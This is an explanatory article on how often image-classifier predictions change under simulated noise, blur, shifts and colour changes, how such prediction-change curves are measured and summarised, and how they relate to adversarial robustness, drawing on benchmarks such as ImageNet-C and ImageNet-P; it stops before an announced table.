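# Stability of classifier predictions under simulated transformations and its relation to adversarial robustness

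## Classifiers, altered inputs and two ways to test them

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "traffic light". Researchers test whether the label holds when the picture is altered. They can simulate camera and weather effects by adding noise, blurring the picture or shifting it by a few pixels, then count how often the label changes. A classifier is stable under those alterations if its label seldom changes. Researchers can also search for a small alteration that makes this particular classifier err. If it keeps the correct label despite the search, it has adversarial robustness. *AR2* (2025), a paper on repairing image classifiers, names resistance to attacks and resistance to common corruptions as the two major types of robustness that researchers study.

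### What a classifier computes

A digital picture is a list of numbers. A colour photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 3,072 values in all. In a University of Washington lecture, Krishna (2025) used a picture of this size to introduce classifiers that compute ten scores from these values, one for each possible label. The classifier predicts the label with the highest score. In general, a classifier takes n input values, scaled here from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and computes one score per label.

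Most classifiers in this field are neural networks, which compute the scores in layers. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes how each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple function to each result. This function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training on labelled pictures sets the weights. The paper's worked example has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and two outputs. For the input (1, 0), the first hidden layer computes 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 − 0 = 1. The second computes 1 + 3 × 1 = 4 and −1 + 2 × 1 = 1. The output scores are 4 and −2 × 4 − 1 = −9, so the prediction is the first label.

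The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores tie, so that a slight change to the input can change the prediction. Suppose a picture has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a classifier gives it a score of 3x₁ + 4x₂ for "light" and always 3 for "dark". The picture (0.5, 0.5) scores 3.5 for "light" and 3 for "dark", so it gets the label "light". The boundary is the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 3. For a network with 3,072 inputs, the boundary is a surface in 3,072-dimensional space, and no short formula describes it. Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that even computing the distance from one picture to the nearest point of the boundary is intractable, so researchers have to approximate it.

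### Simulated transformations

A simulated transformation T_s is a computation that alters an input image with intensity s, and s = 0 leaves the image unchanged. For example, suppose a photograph of a cat contains a row of pixels that crosses from dark fur to a bright wall, and the four neighbouring values at the edge are 0.10, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90. The row stays dark to the left of these pixels and bright to the right.

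Gaussian noise makes the cat look grainy by adding a separate random number to each value, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centered on zero. The intensity is the standard deviation σ of that distribution. At σ = 0.1, one draw might turn the row into 0.16, 0.06, 0.95, 0.78, and another would give different values.

Blur replaces each value with an average over its neighbourhood, and its intensity is the width of that neighbourhood. Averaging over three pixels gives 0.10, 0.37, 0.63, 0.90, which turns the sharp edge into a ramp. A shift moves the whole picture sideways, and its intensity is the number of pixels moved. After a shift of one pixel to the right, the row is 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.90, and hardly any viewer would notice a difference in the cat. Noise and blur are also corruptions, which are transformations that degrade the picture as a camera, the weather or compression might,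 whereas a small shift degrades almost nothing.

### When the label survives

Scoring a classifier on an altered image requires a correct label, which testers copy from the original image instead of labelling the altered one afresh. This is largely uncontroversial for very small changes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) assumed that imperceptibly small changes to an image do not normally change its class. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) compared the practice to a labeller who copies labels from nearby points.

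Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, a benchmark of artificial distortions, state the assumption formally. They assume that the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes while the distribution of the label given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. This is harder to believe at higher intensities. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, and a long enough shift pushes the cat out of the frame. Li and colleagues tuned their highest intensities until either human viewers or a contemporary vision model did no better than guessing. When human viewers can only guess, the label describes the original photograph but nothing people can recognize in the altered one, so an error is weak evidence of a defect in the classifier. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) adjusts the labels of training images according to the strength of the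 transformation, partly on the basis of studies of human vision.

A tester can also compare the predictions on the original and altered pictures without using the true label. Stability tests usually work this way. They still rely on a weaker form of the assumption, since a changed prediction counts against the classifier only if the right answer should have stayed the same.

### How large is an alteration?

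An attack needs a limit on how much it can change the input, or the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. The limit is usually on a norm, a single number that measures the size of the list of changes δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ). The L2 norm is the straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change, regardless of sign. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), the L2 norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and the L-infinity norm is 0.4.

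| Alteration | Values after it | L2 norm of the change | L-infinity norm of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10, 0.10, 0.90, 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 (one draw) | 0.16, 0.06, 0.95, 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Blur over three pixels | 0.10, 0.37, 0.63, 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Shift by one pixel | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The shift is the least noticeable of these alterations but by far the largest in either norm. Norms are convenient for mathematics, and a very small norm guarantees that two pictures look alike, but a change with a large norm can still be hard to notice.

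Goodfellow and colleagues justified using the L-infinity norm by the limited precision of digital images. These often store each value in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than this, and a limit on the L-infinity norm caps the change to each value. The one-pixel shift in the table changes a value by about two hundred steps of 1/255.

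### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the two tests next to each other:

$$\text{corruption robustness}=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{C}}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(c(x))=y\right)\right]$$

$$\text{adversarial robustness}=\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p<b}\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(x+\delta)=y\right)$$

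In both formulas, f is the classifier, x a picture and y its true label. (x, y) ∼ 𝒟 means that the pair is drawn at random from the distribution 𝒟 of pictures and labels, and ℙ is the probability of the event in the brackets. In practice, a tester estimates ℙ as the share of a test set for which the event holds. In the first formula, c is one corruption, c(x) the corrupted picture, 𝒞 the collection of corruptions, and 𝔼 the average over that collection. In the second, δ is the list of changes added to the picture, ‖δ‖ₚ is its size in the chosen norm (p = 2 or p = ∞ for the norms above), b is the budget that size must stay under, and "min" means taking the δ that leaves the fewest correct predictions.

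Both formulas need a small repair. Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper has a misplaced bracket in the first, which *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) prints in the corrected form given here. In the second the minimum stands outside the probability, so that, read literally, a single δ has to serve for every picture at once. Attackers normally choose a new δ for each picture, and the quantity they estimate is

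$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert_p<b\right),$$

which can never be higher than the printed version, because an attacker who may tailor δ to each picture does at least as well as one who may not. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark that measures robustness to both random and adversarial alterations, make the search separately for each input in this way.

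The two tests can give different results for the same picture. The toy classifier labels (0.5, 0.5) "light", and in this example changes are allowed up to an L2 norm of 0.2. A tester who moves a distance of 0.2 in random directions will find that a third of them lead to "dark", and reports that the label holds two times in three. An attacker who knows the scores lowers the pixels in the proportion 3 to 4, straight towards the boundary, and reaches it at (0.44, 0.42), a distance of only 0.1. The picture fails the attacker's test, and would fail even if only one direction in a million led to "dark". *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast. Its worst-case loss is one if any allowed alteration causes an error and zero otherwise, while its probabilistic alternative is the chance of an error when the alteration comes at random from the same set.

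Which number matters depends on what causes the errors. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026, *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*) prefer the random-draw test for medical images, where an unfocused camera or ageing equipment is a realistic source of errors and a worst case may be less representative. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*) were concerned with face recognition and malware detection, where someone may gain by causing an error, and wanted a guarantee covering every alteration within the limit.

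The two tests also provide different evidence. Using more random draws makes the average more precise, but the average still covers only the alterations the tester listed. A successful attack proves that the classifier has a weakness at that picture, while a failed attack proves much less because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, nobody can be certain that a given attack has found the worst alteration. Measured adversarial robustness is therefore an upper estimate unless a mathematical proof backs it. Kwiatkowska and Zhang survey methods for producing such proofs, which require a lot of computation.

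### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" for a picture that a network misclassifies after a hardly perceptible alteration found by optimisation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) stresses that the altered picture and the original can look identical to the human eye. Later definitions often leave out how the picture was found. In *PRBench*, any misclassified input within the limit is an adversarial example, even if random noise produced it.

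Finding an adversarial example requires a direction in which to change the picture, and the gradient of the training loss provides one. The loss is a number that is high when the network gives the true label a low probability, and its gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in each input value. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method moves every value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In the toy classifier this means lowering both pixels equally, and the label changes once ε exceeds 0.5/7, about 0.07. On a photograph of a panda, a step the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image was enough to change the label from GoogLeNet, a network for classifying photographs. Projected gradient descent, the stronger method that Mądry and colleagues favoured, takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves the picture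 back inside the limit whenever a step takes it outside.

Adversarial training puts such a search inside the training of the network. For a training set of N pictures, the aim that Mądry and colleagues set out comes to

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ \text{loss}\left(w;\ x_i+\delta_i;\ y_i\right),$$

where w stands for the network's weights, xᵢ and yᵢ for the i-th picture and its label, δᵢ for the alteration of that picture and 𝒮 for the set of allowed alterations. For each training picture the inner maximum calls for the alteration that raises the loss most. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, and the search starts again, since changes that caused errors under the old weights may be harmless under the new ones. Ordinary data augmentation, by contrast, adds shifted or otherwise transformed pictures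 of the sort that a tester expects to meet later, without consulting the loss.

### ImageNet-C

For the average-case test the best-known set of pictures is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. It applies 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
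- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five preset severities, numbered 1 to 5, which makes 75 corruptions. They range, in the creators' words, "from negligible to pulverizing". Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity, so the fog, for example, differs from one image to the next. All the images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so even those in the Gaussian noise set have slight compression damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four more types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for use while developing a method, which is why some later papers count 19. Shifts and rotations are instead in a companion set, ImageNet-P, which consists of sequences of slight changes.

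The formula for corruption robustness weights corruptions by roughly how often they occur in the real world. Benchmark scores usually weight each type and severity equally, even though frosted glass is less common than poor light. Hendrycks and Dietterich also asked researchers not to train on the test corruptions, so that a good score would reflect robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. Li and colleagues argue that models trained on large collections of web images no longer meet this condition, because many of those images already contain blur and compression damage.

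By definition, a classifier that keeps the right label under every alteration within a limit also keeps it under random alterations within the same limit. But fog or a one-pixel shift can lie far outside the limits that attackers usually observe, and random alterations within a limit may miss the one that an attacker would find. If a classifier passes one of these tests, can we infer anything about how it would do on the other?

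## How a prediction-change curve is defined and measured

Before asking whether stability reveals anything about attacks, a tester needs a way to measure stability. For a classifier f and a simulated transformation T_s, the prediction-change curve is

$$C(s)=\mathbb{P}_{x,\,T_s}\left(f(T_s(x))\neq f(x)\right).$$

The probability is over both the random choice of picture x and the randomness in the transformation, such as the particular noise added. If C(s) = 0.2, a randomly chosen picture has a one in five chance of getting a new label at intensity s. At s = 0, the picture stays the same, so C(0) = 0.

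The formula does not need the true label, which is useful because true labels are often missing once a classifier is in use, as Shen, Hu and colleagues note in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024). But a classifier that labels every picture a cat has a flip rate of zero at every intensity, so a low curve is desirable only if the classifier is also accurate on unaltered pictures.

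"Prediction-change curve" is more a description than an established term, and researchers use several names for the curve or its height. Shen and colleagues plot 1 − C(s) and call it prediction consistency. *Lost in Translation* (2024) uses "consistency" for the same share under random shifts, such as one-pixel shifts. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls the percentage of unchanged predictions "model stability". In *TIVS*, Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call the height at one setting the prediction flip rate. The similarly named "robustness curves" that Levene and Harris (2026) plot in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* show a different quantity, how much a network's error grows, and a classifier can change many labels without making more errors.

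### The procedure

To estimate the curve from N pictures, a tester takes these steps:

1. Run the classifier on the unaltered pictures and store its predictions, including the wrong ones. These are the reference labels.
2. Choose a grid of intensities, beginning close enough to zero that few labels change.
3. At each intensity, draw the transformation K times for each picture and apply it. One draw is enough for a fixed computation such as a three-pixel blur.
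4. Classify the altered pictures and count the labels that differ from the reference.
5. Divide the count by NK, the number of altered pictures at that intensity.
6. Add an error bar to each point.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 compute

$$\hat C(s)=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\left[f\big(T_s^{(k)}(x_i)\big)\neq f(x_i)\right],$$

where the hat marks an estimate, T_s^(k) is the k-th draw, and 𝟙[·] equals one if the statement in the brackets is true and zero otherwise.

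The first step assumes that the classifier gives the same answer each time it sees the same picture. Some of the networks in *Random Spiking* do not, because they randomly replace or switch off some of their parts during prediction. *Random Spiking* runs these networks ten times on each picture and averages the probabilities, which reduces the variation but may not remove it. The tester should also run such a network twice on the unaltered pictures, since some labels will change even at s = 0.

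The curve is measured only at the chosen intensities, so its shape between them is unknown. A finer grid leaves smaller gaps but takes more computing time. For noise, it helps to draw one set of random numbers per picture and multiply it by each intensity in turn. Differences between neighbouring points then come from the change in noise strength, not from a different random draw.

### One picture and many pictures

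A single picture also has a curve, C_x(s), which is the probability that its label changes. The dataset's curve is the average of these curves. Under a fixed blur, C_x(s) is either 0 or 1 at each width, but under random noise it can take any value between 0 and 1. *Persistent Classification* (2024) estimates this probability by sampling many noisy copies of the picture. It measures the picture's stability as the noise level at which the share of copies with the same label as the picture falls to a chosen value.

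The average doesn't show how the changes are distributed across pictures. A flip rate of 20% can mean that every picture changes its label in one draw out of five, or that a fifth of the pictures change every time and the rest never do. Real datasets fall between these extremes. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports that, for the image networks AlexNet and ResNet, the amount of Gaussian noise needed to change the prediction depends on the class of object in the picture.

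For a single picture, the predictions on altered versions can also be compared with either the original prediction or the majority prediction. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a system for detecting adversarial inputs, uses the share of altered versions that disagree with the majority. Suppose a classifier labels the original "cat", and of ten altered versions it labels three "cat" and seven "dog". The flip rate is 70%, because seven labels differ from the original one, while disagreement with the majority is 30%. Disagreement with the majority measures how scattered the predictions are, so it would be zero if all ten altered versions were labeled "dog".

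### Sampling error

With one draw per picture, the estimated flip rate is a simple proportion, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat C(s)\,\big(1-\hat C(s)\big)}{N}}.$$

If 20 labels change among 100 pictures, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 8 percentage points, to either side, so the true flip rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 6,100 pictures. The formula is unreliable when no label changes, because it gives a standard error of zero even though a classifier with a true flip rate of 3% would produce no changes in 100 pictures about one time in twenty.

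Drawing more noise for the same pictures helps less than adding pictures. With K draws for each of N pictures, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(C_x)}{N}+\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[C_x(1-C_x)\right]}{NK},$$

and more draws reduce only the second term. Take 100 pictures, ten draws each and a flip rate of 20%. If every picture has the same one in five chance of changing, the first term is zero and the interval shrinks to ±2.5 points. If a fifth of the pictures always change and the others never do, the second term is zero and the interval stays at ±8 points however often the tester repeats the draws. Treating the 1,000 results as 1,000 separate pictures would give ±2.5 points in both cases, which in the second case is far too narrow.

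The same problem arises when several test items share a picture. Qiao and colleagues tested a model on 192 yes-or-no questions about 32 pictures. To get intervals for the change in accuracy, they drew pictures at random with replacement, kept all the questions about each picture together, recalculated the change, and repeated this 10,000 times. This method, called a cluster bootstrap, also works for flip rates.

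### Why the flip rate differs from the loss of accuracy

Many papers plot accuracy against intensity, but this differs from a prediction-change curve because accuracy can stay nearly the same while many predictions change. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly. At some intensity, 10 pictures go from right to wrong, 6 go from wrong to right, and 4 go from one wrong label to another. Accuracy falls only from 80% to 76%, while the flip rate, the share of pictures whose label changed, is 20%. With so few pictures, the confidence interval for the change in accuracy is −4 ± 8 points, so the tester cannot rule out that accuracy stayed the same.

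Write a for the share of pictures that go from right to wrong, b for the share that go from wrong to right, and d for the share that go from one wrong label to another. If A(s) is accuracy at intensity s, then A(0) − A(s) = a − b and C(s) = a + b + d, which gives

$$C(s)=\big[A(0)-A(s)\big]+2b+d.$$

In the example this is 4 + 12 + 4 = 20 points. The flip rate can therefore never be smaller than the loss of accuracy. It also has an upper limit, because a label can change only if the classifier is wrong about at least one of the two versions:

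$$C(s)\le \big[1-A(0)\big]+\big[1-A(s)\big].$$

If the accuracies are 80% and 76%, the flip rate can be anywhere from 4% to 44%. If they are 99% and 98%, the flip rate must be between 1% and 3%. The two curves therefore give nearly the same information for a very accurate classifier, and they can differ widely only when the classifier makes many errors.

With two possible labels, d is zero, since a wrong answer can only change to the right one. Qiao and colleagues give the identity for this binary case and apply it to TinyLLaVA, a small model that converts a picture into a sequence of feature vectors and passes them to a language model. They alter the vectors instead of the picture. On 64 questions, shuffling the vectors left accuracy unchanged at 78.1% but changed four answers, so two right answers must have become wrong and two wrong answers right. On the larger set of 192 questions, averaged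 over three shuffles, accuracy fell by 0.17 percentage points and the flip rate was 4.69%, or nine questions.

They also rounded the values in the vectors more and more coarsely, which works like rising intensity. Their totals, put through the identity, show how many changes went in each direction:

| Bits kept per value | Answers changed, of 192 | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy (points) |
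|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 45 | 19 | −13.5 |
| 4 | 96 | 77 | 19 | −30.2 |

At 6 bits the flip rate is 33%, about two and a half times the drop in accuracy. At 4 bits half of the answers change, as one would expect if the model were choosing randomly between two answers.

The two measures can also rank classifiers differently. Shen and colleagues found that DeiT-B, a transformer, was more accurate under Gaussian noise than an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L but changed its predictions more often. They interpret the low consistency as a sign of instability. The identity also allows a milder interpretation, since a classifier that starts with higher accuracy has more correct predictions that noise can make wrong.

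### ImageNet-P

ImageNet-P, the set of slight changes that Hendrycks and Dietterich built alongside ImageNet-C, comes with its own version of the flip rate. It has ten types of change, and each picture gives rise to a sequence of more than 30 frames. In the translation sequences, for example, the picture slides sideways one pixel per frame. For m sequences of n frames, Hendrycks and Dietterich define the flip probability as

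$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{\text{number of steps at which the label changes}}{m(n-1)},$$

where a step goes from one frame to the next, so that each sequence has n − 1 of them. The formula compares each frame with the one before it, while C(s) compares every altered picture with the original. Suppose the labels in a five-frame sequence are cat, cat, dog, dog, dog. One of the four steps changes the label, so the flip probability is 25%, although 75% of the later frames differ from the first. For the sequence cat, dog, cat, dog, cat, the flip probability is 100% and only 50% of the later frames differ from the first. Comparing neighbouring frames penalises flickering, which matters in video. Comparing with the original penalises a lasting change. For the noise sequences, whose frames do not build on one another, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each frame with the clean picture, and the result is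 a point on the prediction-change curve at one low noise level.

ResNet-18 has a flip probability of 15.6% on the scale sequences, in which the size of the picture changes slightly from frame to frame, so its label changes between four and five times in every 30 steps. The main score on ImageNet-P is measured relative to an older network, AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each flip probability by AlexNet's to get the Flip Rate, then average the Flip Rates over the ten perturbation types to get the mean Flip Rate, or mFR. ResNet-50's mFR of 58.0% means that it changes its labels 58% as often as AlexNet on average. Dividing by AlexNet's result stops the hardest types from dominating the average, but the ratio doesn't show how often labels change in absolute terms.

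For applications that show the user the five most likely labels, a further measure adds up how far the labels move within the top five, so swapping the first two adds 2 points. A label that drops out of the list counts the same whether it falls to rank 6 or rank 500.

A change that improves a network's score on one dataset can worsen its score on the other. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network, made the network VGG-19 more accurate on ImageNet-C but less stable on ImageNet-P.

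### Stability graphs in IBM's FactSheets

Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, include graphs close to the definition of C(s). A FactSheet is a document in which IBM's researchers record how a model was built and tested. Their example is an object detector, which draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels each box. It has no single prediction to compare, so they used three measures of stability:

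- detection stability, the share of pictures in which the number of boxes stays the same
- set stability, the number of labels that the original and altered pictures have in common, divided by the number that appear in either
- bounding box stability, the same ratio for the areas inside the boxes

In their worked example, the detector finds a person and a teddy bear in the original picture, and a person and a dog in the altered one. Detection stability is 1, because both pictures have two boxes. Set stability is 1/3, because the pictures share one label out of three. Bounding box stability is 0.94. Only set stability reflects the change from teddy bear to dog, so it is the closest of the three to an ordinary flip rate.

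Richards and colleagues applied corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich's collection to 100 pictures and plotted each measure against severity, from 1 to 5. At severity 1, noise and several kinds of blur had already cut stability to about 50%. With 100 pictures, a proportion near one half has a confidence interval of about ±10 points, which is precise enough to show that the detector is unstable but too coarse for comparing similar corruptions. The graphs also omit the most informative part of the curve, between intensity zero and severity 1, where stability under these corruptions fell from 100%, its value by definition at zero, to about 50%.

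The FactSheet has a second set of stability figures for adversarial attacks, for which the researchers counted only lost boxes and labels, not new ones. A picture that only gained a spurious box would be unstable under the first definition of detection stability but stable under the second, so the heights of the two sets of curves are not comparable.

### Changes in class probabilities

Most classifiers also output a probability for each label, and some measures of stability use these probabilities. A software library listed in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines stability in terms of both the prediction and the predicted probabilities. Levene and Harris define one such measure as the average squared difference between a network's outputs with and without noise.

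A label can change when the probabilities barely move. If "cat" goes from 0.51 to 0.49 and "dog" from 0.49 to 0.51, the label changes although each probability has moved by only 0.02. If "cat" falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the label stays the same even though the probability has moved much more. *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (2024) notes that when the training data changes, stable probabilities do not guarantee a stable label, because an arbitrarily small change in them can switch the top class.

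Probabilities show a prediction weakening before the predicted class changes. *The Analysis of the Expected Change in the Classification Probability* derives a formula for the expected change under small random alterations and reports that this measure can separate robust from fragile predictions even when the classifier is highly confident in all of them. However, probabilities are hard to compare across classifiers. Two equally accurate networks may differ in confidence, with one assigning a probability of 0.99 to nearly all its predictions and the other 0.70, so the same change in probability means something different for each. Hendrycks and Dietterich left probabilities out of their flip measure for this reason.

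### Reducing a curve to one number

Researchers often want a single score for ranking classifiers. One option is the area under the curve. Shen and colleagues fit a smooth consistency curve, s_p(v), to their results and compute

$$\hat{\mathcal R}_p=\int_0^1 s_p(v)\,dv,$$

where v is a measure of visual damage that runs from 0 for the original picture to 1 for complete distortion. The integral is the average consistency when every level of damage counts equally. They note that other weights may suit some applications, such as more weight on heavy snow for a classifier in the Arctic.

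The area under a prediction-change curve doesn't show at which intensities the predictions change. A classifier with a flip rate of 10% at every intensity has the same area as one whose flip rate is zero over the first half of the range and 20% over the second. The first would be the worse choice for a camera that usually takes clean pictures. Curves can also cross, as Shen and colleagues found under uniform noise. DeiT-B did better than the smaller DeiT-S up to a damage level of 0.8, then deteriorated quickly and did much worse. The comparison of their areas therefore depends on how much of the range above 0.8 a tester includes.

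Another option is the lowest intensity at which the flip rate reaches a chosen value, such as 10%. This is easy to interpret for someone who knows how much noise a camera produces. But two classifiers that both reach 10% at σ = 0.1 may have flip rates of 15% and 60% at σ = 0.2. Sampling error in the curve also affects the measured intensity, and where the curve is nearly flat, a few changed labels can shift that intensity a lot.

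The slope shows how quickly labels change as intensity rises. It doesn't measure the curve's height, and it is hard to estimate because it depends on a small difference between two uncertain numbers. Levene and Harris reduce this problem by fitting an S-shaped Gompertz curve to their robustness curves and finding three points on the fitted curve: the knee, where it bends upwards most sharply; the inflection point, where it is steepest; and a point between them where the slope is half its maximum.

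To rank the fitted curves, they rescale each one to run from 0 to 1, then measure the share of the noise range over which it lies below the others. By this index, the most robust of their five networks is one that predicts cancer deaths from the calendar year. Yet noise doubles this network's error at an intensity of 0.055, a lower intensity than for any of the other four. Because rescaling removes the height of the curves, the index also misses that this network's error eventually grows more than two hundredfold.

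### Comparing different transformations

A noise level of 0.1, a blur three pixels wide and a rotation of 5 degrees have no common unit. A flip rate of 10% at each of these settings does not show that noise, blur and rotation affect a classifier equally, because a tester could have chosen a rotation of 10 degrees instead. Areas and slopes also depend on the choice of scale, since stretching the horizontal axis changes both. A benchmark's five severities may not be comparable either, because severity 3 of fog may not do as much damage as severity 3 of blur. A norm is a common unit, but a change with a large norm can be almost invisible, as the earlier one-pixel shift showed.

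Even for a single transformation, one setting can affect two pictures differently. In Shen and colleagues' example, brightening makes objects harder to see in an already bright picture and easier to see in a dark one. They therefore replace the setting with an estimate of visual damage, v = max(0, 1 − VIF), where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives in the altered picture. They draw settings at random, compute v for every altered picture, and group the pictures by v before measuring consistency.

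For the nine corruptions that Shen and colleagues checked, ImageNet-C's pictures cover only 33% to 59% of the range of visual damage on this scale, depending on the corruption. The Gaussian noise pictures lie almost entirely in the upper half. This incomplete coverage can affect rankings. Two versions of a network called NoisyMix have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but one does better when the test covers the full range. VIF works only for changes to pixel values, so it provides no common scale for noise and rotation.

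### Why a curve need not rise steadily

Stronger alterations usually change more labels, but the definition does not require this. Rotation is the clearest exception. In *Studying Invariances*, the networks' confidence in the correct label is high again at 180 degrees for objects with an axis of symmetry, and for an orange it stays constant at every angle. A prediction-change curve for symmetrical objects could therefore rise towards 90 degrees and then fall. Such a curve would cross 10% more than once, so the intensity at which it reaches 10% is ambiguous.

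Smaller dips occur with other transformations. *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (2024), a study of errors in recognising handwritten digits, reports that for snow and impulse noise, accuracy rose slightly from the first to the second of ten intensities. The flip rate may not have fallen, since accuracy also rises when more labels change from wrong to right. Levene and Harris note that at low noise levels the error may fluctuate around its starting value by chance, which is enough to explain a dip smaller than the error bars. Shen and colleagues smooth out such fluctuations by fitting a curve that can only move in one direction, but this would also flatten a real recovery like the one at 180 degrees.

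At high intensities the curve tends to level off, often below 100%. Suppose the noise is so strong that a digit classifier labels every image "5". If it assigned the ten labels equally often without noise, the flip rate levels off at 90%, because the images it had already labelled "5" count as unchanged.

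## What the curves show under noise, blur and colour change

A classifier that tolerates one kind of change, such as noise, may be sensitive to another, such as blur or a change in colour. To measure this sensitivity, some researchers count how many predictions change, while others measure the loss of accuracy.

### What each transformation does to a picture

Suppose part of a photograph shows finely striped fur, with pixels that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6. At σ = 0.1, Gaussian noise changes the difference between two neighbouring pixels by about √2 × 0.1 = 0.14, which makes stripes that differ by 0.2 hard to see. Larger shapes stay visible because the noise mostly cancels out over an area, so the average of 100 pixels changes by only about 0.01. Noise therefore hides the object's fine detail by adding unrelated fine detail.

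Blur removes fine detail instead. Gaussian blur is a convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using the same table of weights (the kernel) everywhere. Along one row of pixels, the blurred value is

$$x'_i=\sum_j k_j\,x_{i+j},\qquad k_j=\frac{e^{-j^2/2w^2}}{\sum_l e^{-l^2/2w^2}},$$

where w is the width of the blur. For w = 1 and a kernel of five pixels, the weights are about 0.05, 0.24, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.05. The stripes at 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.498 and 0.502, which is a difference of about one step in an 8-bit image. A large patch of even brightness stays the same.

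A hue shift changes an image's colours but not its shapes. Software converts each pixel from red, green and blue into hue, saturation and value. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Saturation is how vivid the colour is, and value is the largest of the three original numbers. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) defines a hue shift as adding the same angle to every pixel's hue, wrapping around at 360°. A red pixel (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) becomes orange (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) after a 30° shift and green (0.2, 0.8, 0.2) after 120°. Grey pixels have no hue, so they do not change.

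A hue rotation destroys almost no information, since rotating back by the same angle restores the picture. But it breaks the usual link between an object and its colour, and it changes how bright the colours look. The usual formula for converting colours to grey gives 0.38 for the red pixel and 0.55 for the green one, so even a network that used only brightness could change its prediction.

### Early measurements of noise and blur

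*Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) measured the accuracy of four networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Average accuracy was below 20% at a noise standard deviation of 90 (about 0.35 if pixel values run from 0 to 1), although people could still easily recognize the objects. Moderate blur also reduced accuracy considerably. JPEG compression had little effect until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100.

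Dodge and Karam also looked at the outputs of individual layers in VGG-16, the most accurate of the four networks. Blur changed the first layer's outputs only slightly but the last convolutional layer's outputs a lot, so small differences grew as they passed through the network. Noise clearly changed even the first layer's outputs. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos and colleagues (2017) tested how well both people and networks recognized objects in degraded images.

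### Changed predictions under hue and saturation shifts

Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues (2023), in *Color-Dependent Prediction Stability of Popular CNN Image Classification Architectures*, counted how often colour changes altered the predictions of five ImageNet-trained networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. They rotated each picture's hue around the whole circle in steps of 10° and compared each new predicted label with the one for the original picture, whether or not the original prediction was correct. They also varied saturation by changing a gain g from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, where 0 gives a black-and-white copy, 1 the original and 2 the most vivid version.

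The table gives their results as flip rates, averaged over the settings in each range, with the networks in order of accuracy.

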